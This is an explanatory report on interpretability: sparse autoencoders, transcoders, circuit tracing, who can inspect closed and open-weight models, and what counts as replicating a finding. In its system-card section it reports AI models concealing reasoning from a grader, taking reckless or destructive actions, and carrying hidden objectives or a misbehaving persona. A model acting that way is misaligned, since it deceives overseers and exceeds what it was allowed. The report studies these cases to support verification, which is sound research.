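# Checking developers' interpretability claims with released models and feature dictionaries

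## Features, dictionaries and circuits, and who can inspect them

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model arrives at its output by examining the computation inside it. Most of the models studied are large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, in such a network. Because no one writes them by hand, even a model's developers start out knowing little about how it works. Some developers, notably Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published findings about what happens inside their own models.

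Claude is a closed model, meaning that Anthropic keeps the weights and outsiders see only the outputs. Other researchers who want to check an interpretability finding about Claude usually use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and inspect. Common choices are Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Understanding these checks requires some vocabulary and a little linear algebra.

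### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

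A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the state after layer l as a running sum:

h(l) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(l) + m(l)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, and a(k) and m(k) are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP at layer k. This running vector is called the residual stream. A course by the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, traces the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and compares it with one stored vector per word in its vocabulary, which gives the probabilities for the next token. The residual stream carries the results of earlier layers to later ones, so it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far.

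### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious things to examine are neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP. Some track one recognisable thing, but many don't. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, and a researcher learns very little from knowing that it is active.

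The usual explanation is superposition. Suppose a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly so. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons, provided that few of them occur at the same time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and recover them. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were mostly zero, it represented extra ones along overlapping directions.

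When features overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. A nonlinear step that cuts off small values can remove much of this noise. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks. Still, if superposition is right, the units worth reading are directions, which someone has to find first.

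### Sparse autoencoders and feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that searches for those directions. Researchers run the language model over a great deal of text, save the activations from one place in it, and train the SAE to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In its basic form it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

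f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The vector x is the activation, with n entries. W has one row per feature, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so f is a list of M nonnegative feature activations. M is normally much larger than n. Each column of D is one feature's direction, b and c are constant offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The SAE is trained to minimize the loss, without labels for which concepts to find. The first term of the loss measures how far x̂ is from x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total feature activation and is scaled by λ.

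In an invented example, n = 3, M = 5 and x = (3, −1, −2). Each row of W equals the corresponding feature's direction, every entry of b is −0.2, and c is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Wx | f, after the offset and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Only features 1 and 5 are active. The decoder adds 2.8 times the first direction to 2.0 times the fifth and gets x̂ = (2.8, −1.2, −1.6). The errors are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, so the squared error is 0.24. With λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 × 4.8 = 2.4, and the loss is 2.64.

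Three features can also reconstruct (3, −1, −2) exactly, using 3 of feature 1, 0.5 of feature 2 and 2.5 of feature 5. But their total activity is 6, which makes the loss 3.0, so training would favour the less accurate two-feature version. At λ = 0.1, the three-feature version has the lower loss, 0.60 against 0.72. The number of features that seem to be "in" an activation therefore depends partly on λ, which the researcher picks.

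The same directions can also interfere with each other. If features 2 and 5 are both present at strength 2, the activation is (0, 0.8, −1.6). The reading for each feature is then 0.8 before the offset instead of 2, because their directions partly cancel. This interference does little harm if the two features rarely occur together.

Published SAEs vary this recipe. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, multiplies each term of the penalty by the length of that feature's decoder column, so the SAE can't reduce the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind release of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses a JumpReLU, which zeroes anything below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Its penalty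 depends on how many features are active, regardless of how strong they are.

A feature dictionary is the full set of learned features. One dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, used in *DECODE* (2026), breaks a residual stream of 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Even a good reconstruction does not prove that the model itself computes with these features.

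### How a feature gets its label

After training, features are identified only by number. To name one, researchers run the model and the SAE over a large body of text and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages. A person can guess the theme from these, but no one can do that for millions of features, so researchers usually use a language model instead. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, puts markers around the most strongly activating tokens in each passage and asks the model to explain the feature.

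A second model call then tests the label. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare several such tests. In detection, the scoring model uses the label to sort passages into ones that should activate the feature and ones that should not. In simulation, it predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers traditionally run it only on activating passages. A label that also fits plenty of text where the feature is inactive would then pass the test.

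These scores are less reliable for individual features than they look. Van der Ben and colleagues re-ran the scoring with a fresh random draw of example passages from the same body of text. Average scores barely changed, but on three of their four measures the ten best-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. They tested only two models, one of them very small, but a high score for an individual feature still deserves some suspicion until someone reproduces it.

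Naming a feature after its strongest examples can also mislead. *Scaling Monosemanticity* has a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* had already reported that the feature activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, so the label describes its strong activations more accurately than its weak ones.

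### Correlational and causal evidence

The evidence so far is correlational, because it shows when a feature is active. A claim that the feature does something in the model needs causal evidence, which comes from changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes.

Templeton and colleagues gathered both correlational and causal evidence for a feature they tied to errors in computer code. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It also fired on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was neither a general typo detector nor specific to one programming language. They noted that this evidence is correlational. They then forced the feature to three times its maximum while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there. When they forced it to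 a large negative value on buggy code, the model gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. The effects in both directions match the label and are good evidence for it, but they cover only one feature out of a million.

The texts that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output can suggest different labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but turning it up makes the model write about war. The feature seems to promote phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which a label based on the activating texts alone would miss. The paper also reports a test across many features, in which a judge model saw a feature's label and three sets of generated text, and had to pick the set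 produced by turning up that feature. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right about 49% of the time with labels based on activating texts, and about 57% with labels based on the words that the feature's direction favours in the output. Guessing would give 33%.

A few techniques recur in nearly every test of an interpretability claim, and it matters which kind of evidence each one yields.

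A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read information from a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. Its evidence is correlational, because a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding to a feature's activation, or fixing it at a chosen value, while the model runs. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one edits the feature list, decodes it, and replaces the original activation with the result. In the numerical example, raising feature 5 from 2 to 10 changes the reconstruction to (2.8, −6, −8), and every later layer uses that vector. Researchers can also steer without an SAE by adding any vector they think represents a concept.

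Ablating a feature means removing it to see what the model can no longer do. In the example, setting feature 1 to zero leaves (0, −1.2, −1.6). Researchers also ablate neurons, attention heads and whole layers.

Steering and ablation give causal evidence, but people often conclude too much from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If certain activations predict refusal, an earlier layer might be encoding something else that drives both. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows an effect on the prompts tested, but not that this is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards). They argue that interpretability papers often report correlational evidence in causal language, and they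 cite cases where a probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

### Transcoders and circuits

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model but does not show how the model got from one point to the next. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP. It learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built at Anthropic, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature takes its input from a single layer's residual stream, but it helps to predict what the MLPs in that layer and every later layer will output.

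A circuit is a set of connected components or features that researchers believe produces a behaviour. By replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders, they can calculate how much each feature contributed to the next on one prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph. However, the replacement model may compute the same answer differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change a feature in the original model and check whether the other features and the output shift as the graph predicts.

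### Who can inspect a model

All of these operations need the weights. Reading activations requires running the network and saving its intermediate numbers. Training a dictionary requires doing this for billions of tokens (4 to 16 billion for each SAE in Gemma Scope). Steering and ablation require overwriting those numbers during a run.

Outsiders can do none of this on a closed model. An API, the interface through which a company sells access to a model, returns text, and Chlenski and colleagues write that most widely used models add, at best, the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens. They had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their study because neither gave users even those log-probabilities. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) knew of no closed model that provides its internal states. They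 conclude that closed models are not sufficient for mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internals, and that open-weight models are only sometimes sufficient, because some questions also require the training data or the training code. Researchers without the hardware to run a large open-weight model can reach its internals through shared services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States.

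Publishing a model's features does not give outsiders the access they need to test them. Anthropic posted examples of the texts that activate Claude 3 Sonnet's features, and anyone can read them. But nobody outside the company can run a new sentence through the model to see whether the code-error feature responds. Even the full dictionary would not make this possible, because outsiders would also need the model's internal activations. Companies also retire old models, and Michaelov and colleagues point out that research on a retired closed model can no longer be replicated.

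Outsiders cannot re-run an experiment on the internals of a closed model unless the company gives them access. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) wanted to re-examine a 2025 Anthropic experiment on concept injection, in which a researcher added a concept's vector to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. They write in a footnote that they could not replicate it directly because the model is not accessible outside Anthropic. They ran their own version on four open-weight models instead.

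## What developers reported on closed models and what they released

The findings in this table come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and outsiders have since tried to check most of them. The last column lists what the company published beyond its written account. These materials never included the model's weights or its feature dictionary.

| Date | Model | Method | Claim | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
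| May 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet | SAEs on the middle layer | Features stand for abstract concepts, and steering them changes behaviour | Browsable example texts |
| June 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4 | SAE with 16 million features | SAEs work on a very large model and improve predictably with size | Training code, browsable example texts |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT and attribution graphs | The model plans rhymes ahead and reasons through intermediate steps | Browsable graphs with their prompts; code two months later |
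| March 2025 | A Claude model that Anthropic trained to have a hidden objective | SAEs, searches of the training data, ordinary questioning | Three of four teams found the objective | Worked examples |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | SAE features before and after fine-tuning | A "toxic persona" feature drives broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad examples | Training data, test questions |
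| October 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features, probes, attribution graphs | The model tracks the length of a line in characters to decide where to break it | Worked examples |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Concept injection | The models sometimes notice and name the injected concept | Prompts |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Emotion vectors and steering | Representations of emotion concepts influence behaviour | Method, worked examples |
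| April to June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | SAE features and other analyses of activations | The models represent some of their own actions as transgressive while taking them | Feature labels and examples |

### What the companies kept back

Anthropic did not release Claude 3 Sonnet's weights or the three dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues call the model proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They also leave out its size and the units on some plots, and they use a simplified tokenizer in place of the real one. They do give the loss function, the sparsity coefficient and the dictionary sizes, so another group can train similar dictionaries on a different model. Readers can also click on a feature to see both a random sample of the texts that activate it and the strongest examples, which is enough to argue about its label.

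OpenAI released more of its method. Alongside the GPT-4 results, Gao and colleagues published their training code and a set of working SAEs, but the SAEs were for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. Outsiders can therefore check whether the training method works, but not what it found in GPT-4.

Some of the later claims are easier to check because they don't depend on a dictionary. For concept injection, Anthropic made a concept's vector by recording activations on prompts about the concept and subtracting the average activations for other words. It made the emotion vectors in a similar way, from stories about characters who feel the emotion. Anyone with an open-weight model can make such vectors in an afternoon. The GPT-4o work needs an SAE, but others can use OpenAI's training data to at least produce the same misbehaviour in another model. The hidden-objective audit takes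 the most work to repeat, because an outsider first has to train a model with a similar hidden objective.

### Interpretability in the 2026 system cards

The newest claims, which are also the hardest to check, appear in system cards, the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with each model. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic analysed "overly aggressive actions" and included a long section on the model's internals. According to the notes in *White-Box Interpretability*, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) was trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

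*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes one training episode from that card. According to IST, the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader but wrote none of this in its scratchpad. The evidence for that reasoning is Anthropic's interpretation of the activations, which no one could check from the text alone. IST also notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model, so an outsider could not try the same prompts on the version that misbehaved.

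The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 makes a related claim about the reckless or destructive actions the model sometimes takes in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". "Aware" is a strong word here, because the analyses may show only that a set of features was active.

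Anthropic has continued the practice since. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about four pages on the model's internals, out of more than 200. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a section on the same subject in the November card.

### Dictionaries for open-weight models

Training a full set of dictionaries takes a lot of compute and storage, so most outside work depends on a few releases. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues report that saving Gemma 2 9B's activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer takes about 115 terabytes at 4 bytes per number. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 petabytes) and used more than 20% as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. It produced over 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels.

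Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025, although it had by then made SAE research a lower priority. The release covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters. Neither the announcement nor the technical paper gives a figure for compute.

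The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoders for every layer, along with SAEs for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. It also describes crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once, in this case four. For some settings, McDougall and colleagues retrained the same dictionary from different random starting points, so users can check whether a feature appears every time. The two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, also have CLTs.

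A researcher can load one of these SAEs with a few lines of Python. In the *Gemma Scope 2* model card, Google recommends dictionaries of about 64,000 or 256,000 features for most purposes, with roughly 30 to 60 features active per token.

Released SAEs cover other model families less fully. Llama Scope, from He and colleagues (2024), has SAEs for every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released an SAE for only one of the 80 layers in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. It has also released SAEs for DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

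The main new release of 2026 is *Qwen-Scope*, from Alibaba's Qwen Team. It provides two SAEs for every layer of seven models, 544 in all. The SAEs read only the residual stream, and the release includes no transcoders.

*Qwen-Scope* also includes a claim that outsiders can check. A Qwen3 model had mixed Chinese text into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen Team ranked the features active on that answer, found a strong one for Chinese (number 6159), and suppressed it. The Chinese text then disappeared. The developer chose this single example, but the models and dictionaries are public, so anyone can try the same method on other prompts.

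Individuals now train dictionaries too. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model. Its maker trained each SAE on 110 million tokens of code, compared with at least 4 billion tokens of general text for each SAE in Gemma Scope. The suite is therefore probably a poor place to look for an emotion feature, for example.

| Release | Models | Coverage | Largest dictionary (features) |
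|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs (2024) | GPT-2 small | SAEs, all layers | 131,000 |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | SAEs, all layers; transcoders for 2B only | 1 million |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 27B | SAEs, three layers | 131,000 |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs and transcoders, all layers | 131,000 |
| Goodfire (2025) | Llama 3.3 70B | SAE, one layer | 65,000 |
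| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | SAEs and transcoders, all layers; CLTs for 270M and 1B only | 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B | SAEs, all layers, residual stream only | 131,000 |

### Tools for tracing circuits and browsing features

In May 2025, two months after the Claude 3.5 Haiku results, Anthropic released a library called circuit-tracer. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that a user can enter a prompt, get an attribution graph for a supported open-weight model, and then test the graph by changing a feature's value. Anthropic and its collaborators first applied the library to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

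The early Gemma graphs used the single-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope, whereas Anthropic had used a CLT on Claude. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that single-layer transcoders can also reveal circuits. It uses a set for Qwen3 by Hanna and colleagues, with 163,840 features in each transcoder. But their graphs tend to be messier than CLT graphs. McDougall and colleagues compared the two kinds on Gemma 3 1B and found that the CLT graphs needed fewer features to account for the same share of the influence on the output.

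CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B now exist. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used them with their author's permission, while the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 transcoders in the same study have open licences.

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature dictionaries, lets users look at features without downloading anything. On its *gemma-3-27b* page, visitors can browse features by layer and see the texts that activate them. Some pages also let visitors enter a new sentence and search for the features it activates. That search is disabled on the *Qwen Scope* page, so visitors there see stored examples, much as with Claude 3 Sonnet. But they can download the Qwen model and its dictionary and run the sentence themselves, which they can't do with Claude 3 Sonnet.

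### How far apart the two sides are

Anthropic has not published the size of any Claude model in the table, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so outsiders can't say exactly how much smaller the open models are. The gap is probably very wide for circuits, because the largest model with a public CLT has about 2 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Haiku is almost certainly far larger.

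The compute and memory that CLTs require are a likely reason the public ones are so small. A CLT feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. That means covering 351 pairs of layers in Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, and 1,953 in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and needs vectors more than four times as long.

The age of the released models is less of a problem for the older claims. Gemma 2 came out within months of Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the Qwen3.5 models are newer than the Claude Opus models in the introspection experiment. The gap is much larger for the system cards. Gemma 3 was about 20 months old when Anthropic released its latest models in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A 27-billion-parameter model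 from early 2025 is a poor substitute for them, especially for testing claims about what a model represents during long, independent work.

The dictionaries also differ in size, but by less than their total feature counts suggest. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, while the widest Gemma dictionaries have about 1 million. But Templeton and colleagues found that 65% of the 34 million never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did. Their smallest dictionary has 1,048,576 features, the same number as the widest ones in the first Gemma Scope, and only about 2% of them never activated.

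A dictionary's width still affects whether someone can find a particular feature. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the 34-million-feature dictionary. In the 1-million-feature dictionary, Templeton and colleagues describe a feature for famous tourist attractions, which responds to the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel as well as the bridge. An outsider who searches a Gemma dictionary for something equally specific may find only a broader feature, which would be weak evidence about whether Gemma has the specific concept.

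Many of the released dictionaries also describe an earlier stage of training than the Claude 3 Sonnet features, which came from the finished assistant, after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Most of the first Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2 before that training, and all of Qwen-Scope except the SAEs for Qwen3.5 27B covers Qwen models at the same early stage. Gemma Scope 2 covers both stages. For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues further trained the existing dictionaries on Gemma's own replies to users' prompts, so this release is the closest match for claims about how an assistant behaves.

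## What counts as replicating a finding on a different model

An outsider who tests a finding about Claude on Gemma has to use a different model, usually a different feature dictionary, and often different prompts. If the finding doesn't replicate, any of these differences could be the reason, or the original finding could be wrong. Psychologists and philosophers of science have argued over similar cases for years, and many of their distinctions apply to language models.

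### Four kinds of check

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls a result reproducible if the same data, code and methods produce it again, and replicable if a new study with its own data produces a consistent result. Interpretability research needs finer categories because researchers can change the model and the test separately.

| Kind of check | Model | Procedure | What a failure suggests |
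|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Same | Same, with the original materials | An error or a missing step in the original work |
| Re-analysis | Same | New test of the same finding | The original interpretation was wrong or too broad |
| Replication | Different | Same, as far as the new model allows | The finding was wrong, or holds only for some models |
| Extension | Usually different | New procedure or new task | The finding has a limit |

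Even reproduction can reveal problems. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that searched for the circuit a model uses to predict acronyms. When an automated evaluator re-ran the work, it found an overlapping circuit, but the score for how well the circuit matched the model was 0.72, not the original 0.66. The discrepancy appeared in all three runs, which suggests a fault in the original evaluation.

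In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) define a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about the earlier claim. A success has to raise confidence in the claim and a failure has to lower it, so repeating the procedure is not enough. Many psychology studies meet only the first condition, because people are ready to explain a failure away. Nosek and Errington call these generalizability tests. They recommend deciding beforehand whether a study is a replication or a generalizability test, since researchers who already know the result can easily dismiss a failure as "not really a replication".

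Researchers can't always know beforehand which differences matter. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, who showed that a frog's vagus nerve releases a chemical that acts on the heart. Later attempts to replicate this failed, including Loewi's own, until someone realised that the original experiment had used winter frogs. A frog's heart is much less sensitive to the chemical in summer. A finding about a language model could likewise depend on the model's size or chat training without researchers knowing it.

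Machery (2020), in *What Is a Replication?*, defines a replication as a study that draws a new sample of whatever the original researchers treated as a random factor, meaning one interchangeable sample from a larger group. On this view, a test on Llama replicates a Claude finding only if the original researchers treated Claude as one example of a language model. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that the account is too restrictive about what one may generalise from a replication and misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalising. Their objection matters here because nobody can draw a random sample of language models. Companies and research groups build the models that suit them, and outsiders test whichever ones they can download.

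### Claims about one model, about a tool and about models in general

Whether a result on Llama bears on a finding about Claude depends on the type of claim. An existence claim is that a particular model contains something, for example that Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. A method claim is that a tool finds causes, for example that attribution graphs identify the features that produce an output. A generality claim is about what language models do in general.

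Suppose someone searches Llama for a circuit that plans rhymes ahead and finds none (a null result). If the search was good enough to find such a circuit, the result refutes the claim that all language models plan their rhymes, but Claude 3.5 Haiku may still plan its own. Most general claims are vaguer than "all language models". One null result makes a claim like "language models usually plan rhymes" less likely without refuting it.

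When the claim is about a method, the same null result is ambiguous, because either Llama has no such circuit or the tool missed it. To tell which, researchers need to test the tool on a case where they already know the answer. Differences in procedure can also change the result. Two studies of concept injection reached conflicting conclusions about the same Llama model.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) borrows psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general rules. Trott thinks most interpretability research aims at general rules, although each study looks at one or a few models, with a particular architecture, starting weights and training data. A developer that wants to know whether Claude is safe has good reason to do idiographic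 research, but outsiders can mostly test only the general version of its claims.

### When two circuits are the same

A test on a second model also needs a standard for what counts as the same finding. Trott proposes five possible criteria: function, position, training history, relations between components, and geometry.

For a finding to replicate, both models must at least have a part that does the same job, though the parts can be in different places. Much of the evidence concerns attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect the first head in layer 3 to do the same thing in two models, even if the models have the same design and training data.

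A stricter criterion is that the components are connected in the same way. An induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. It needs one attention head that attends to the previous token and another that uses the first head's output to find what followed the current token last time. Two models that both have this pair of heads, connected in this way, have more in common than two models that can both continue a repeated sequence.

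Trott tested position and training history on Pythia, a family of open-weight models from EleutherAI, which also released copies saved during training. The study covered four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds (different starting weights) for each. In each model, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared at about the same time in every model, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. But in the smallest model the heads ended up in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and positions varied even more between sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not show that they have the same effect on the output.

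Other comparisons also suggest that position is a poor criterion. *Beyond Patching* (2026) grouped tasks by the circuits that support them in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and got almost the same groups in both models. But the heads that all the tasks share were in early layers in GPT-2 and in middle and late layers in Pythia. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that two models that process computer code had circuitry for the same concepts, but in different layers. Models also differ in the layers they use to count the characters in a line.

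Geometry is harder to compare, because two models can use the same features with different coordinates. One training run might represent French text as the direction (1, 0) and another as (0, 1). *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the features from two runs with different random seeds match only after a suitable rotation of the activation space, so comparing the raw directions would miss the match.

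Requiring all five criteria would rule out nearly every replication. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) likewise calls an exact match of components too restrictive. The sensible standard is to require a match in function and in whatever else the original claim mentions. For example, position must also match if the claim is that a model plans ahead in its middle layers, but not if the claim is only that it plans ahead.

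### How much models have in common

The best evidence that circuits recur comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. In one task, indirect object identification, the model has to finish "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 had found "name-mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. These heads also appeared in the Pythia models after 2 to 8 billion tokens, at about the time the models learned the task.

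Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the models kept using the same steps. For each step, they ablated the heads expected to matter and compared the effect with that of ablating every head that could matter. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and for name-movers, the heads that determine the final name, the share was above 70%. These scores stayed stable as training continued, even though individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion.

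The match was imperfect. Pythia-160M lacks the heads that larger models use to detect repeated names. Some heads make an already repeated word less likely, which worsens GPT-2's performance on this task but improves Pythia's. Tigges and colleagues studied only one model family and tasks that small models can do, and they expect that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

Individual neurons match much less often. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 with the same design and training data but different random seeds. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activity correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the correlation that a randomly rotated set of neurons would give, and called a neuron universal if the average difference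 was above 0.5. About 1.3% of neurons passed in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304), compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

The universal neurons are few, but they seem to be important. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), setting them to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the other neurons to zero changed the predictions very little.

These results are compatible. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish models that carry out the same steps from models whose individual components do the same jobs. The Pythia circuits show similarity in the steps, while the neuron counts measure similarity in the components. If features are directions spread over many neurons, two models can have the same features and hardly any matching neurons. So the 1 to 5% figure probably greatly underestimates what the models have in common.

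Similarity between model families may also depend on the layer. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity of representations on a scale from 0 to 1 and found a score of 0.875 before the point where the models settle on an answer and 0.274 after it. On that evidence, findings about how models read their input should transfer better than findings about how they reason. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits differ between architectures at around 1 billion parameters. According to the paper, a circuit from Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4 if those differences persist in the largest models, but nobody knows whether they do. Developers' published findings tend to concern complicated behaviour in very large models, where the evidence for universality is weakest.

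### Several circuits for one behaviour

Comparing circuits is even harder if one model has several circuits for the same behaviour. Suppose a tiny network has two hidden neurons that both copy the input, and an output neuron that turns on if either of them does. A researcher could remove the first neuron and conclude that the second is the circuit, or the other way round. Each circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so statisticians would call the explanation non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer.

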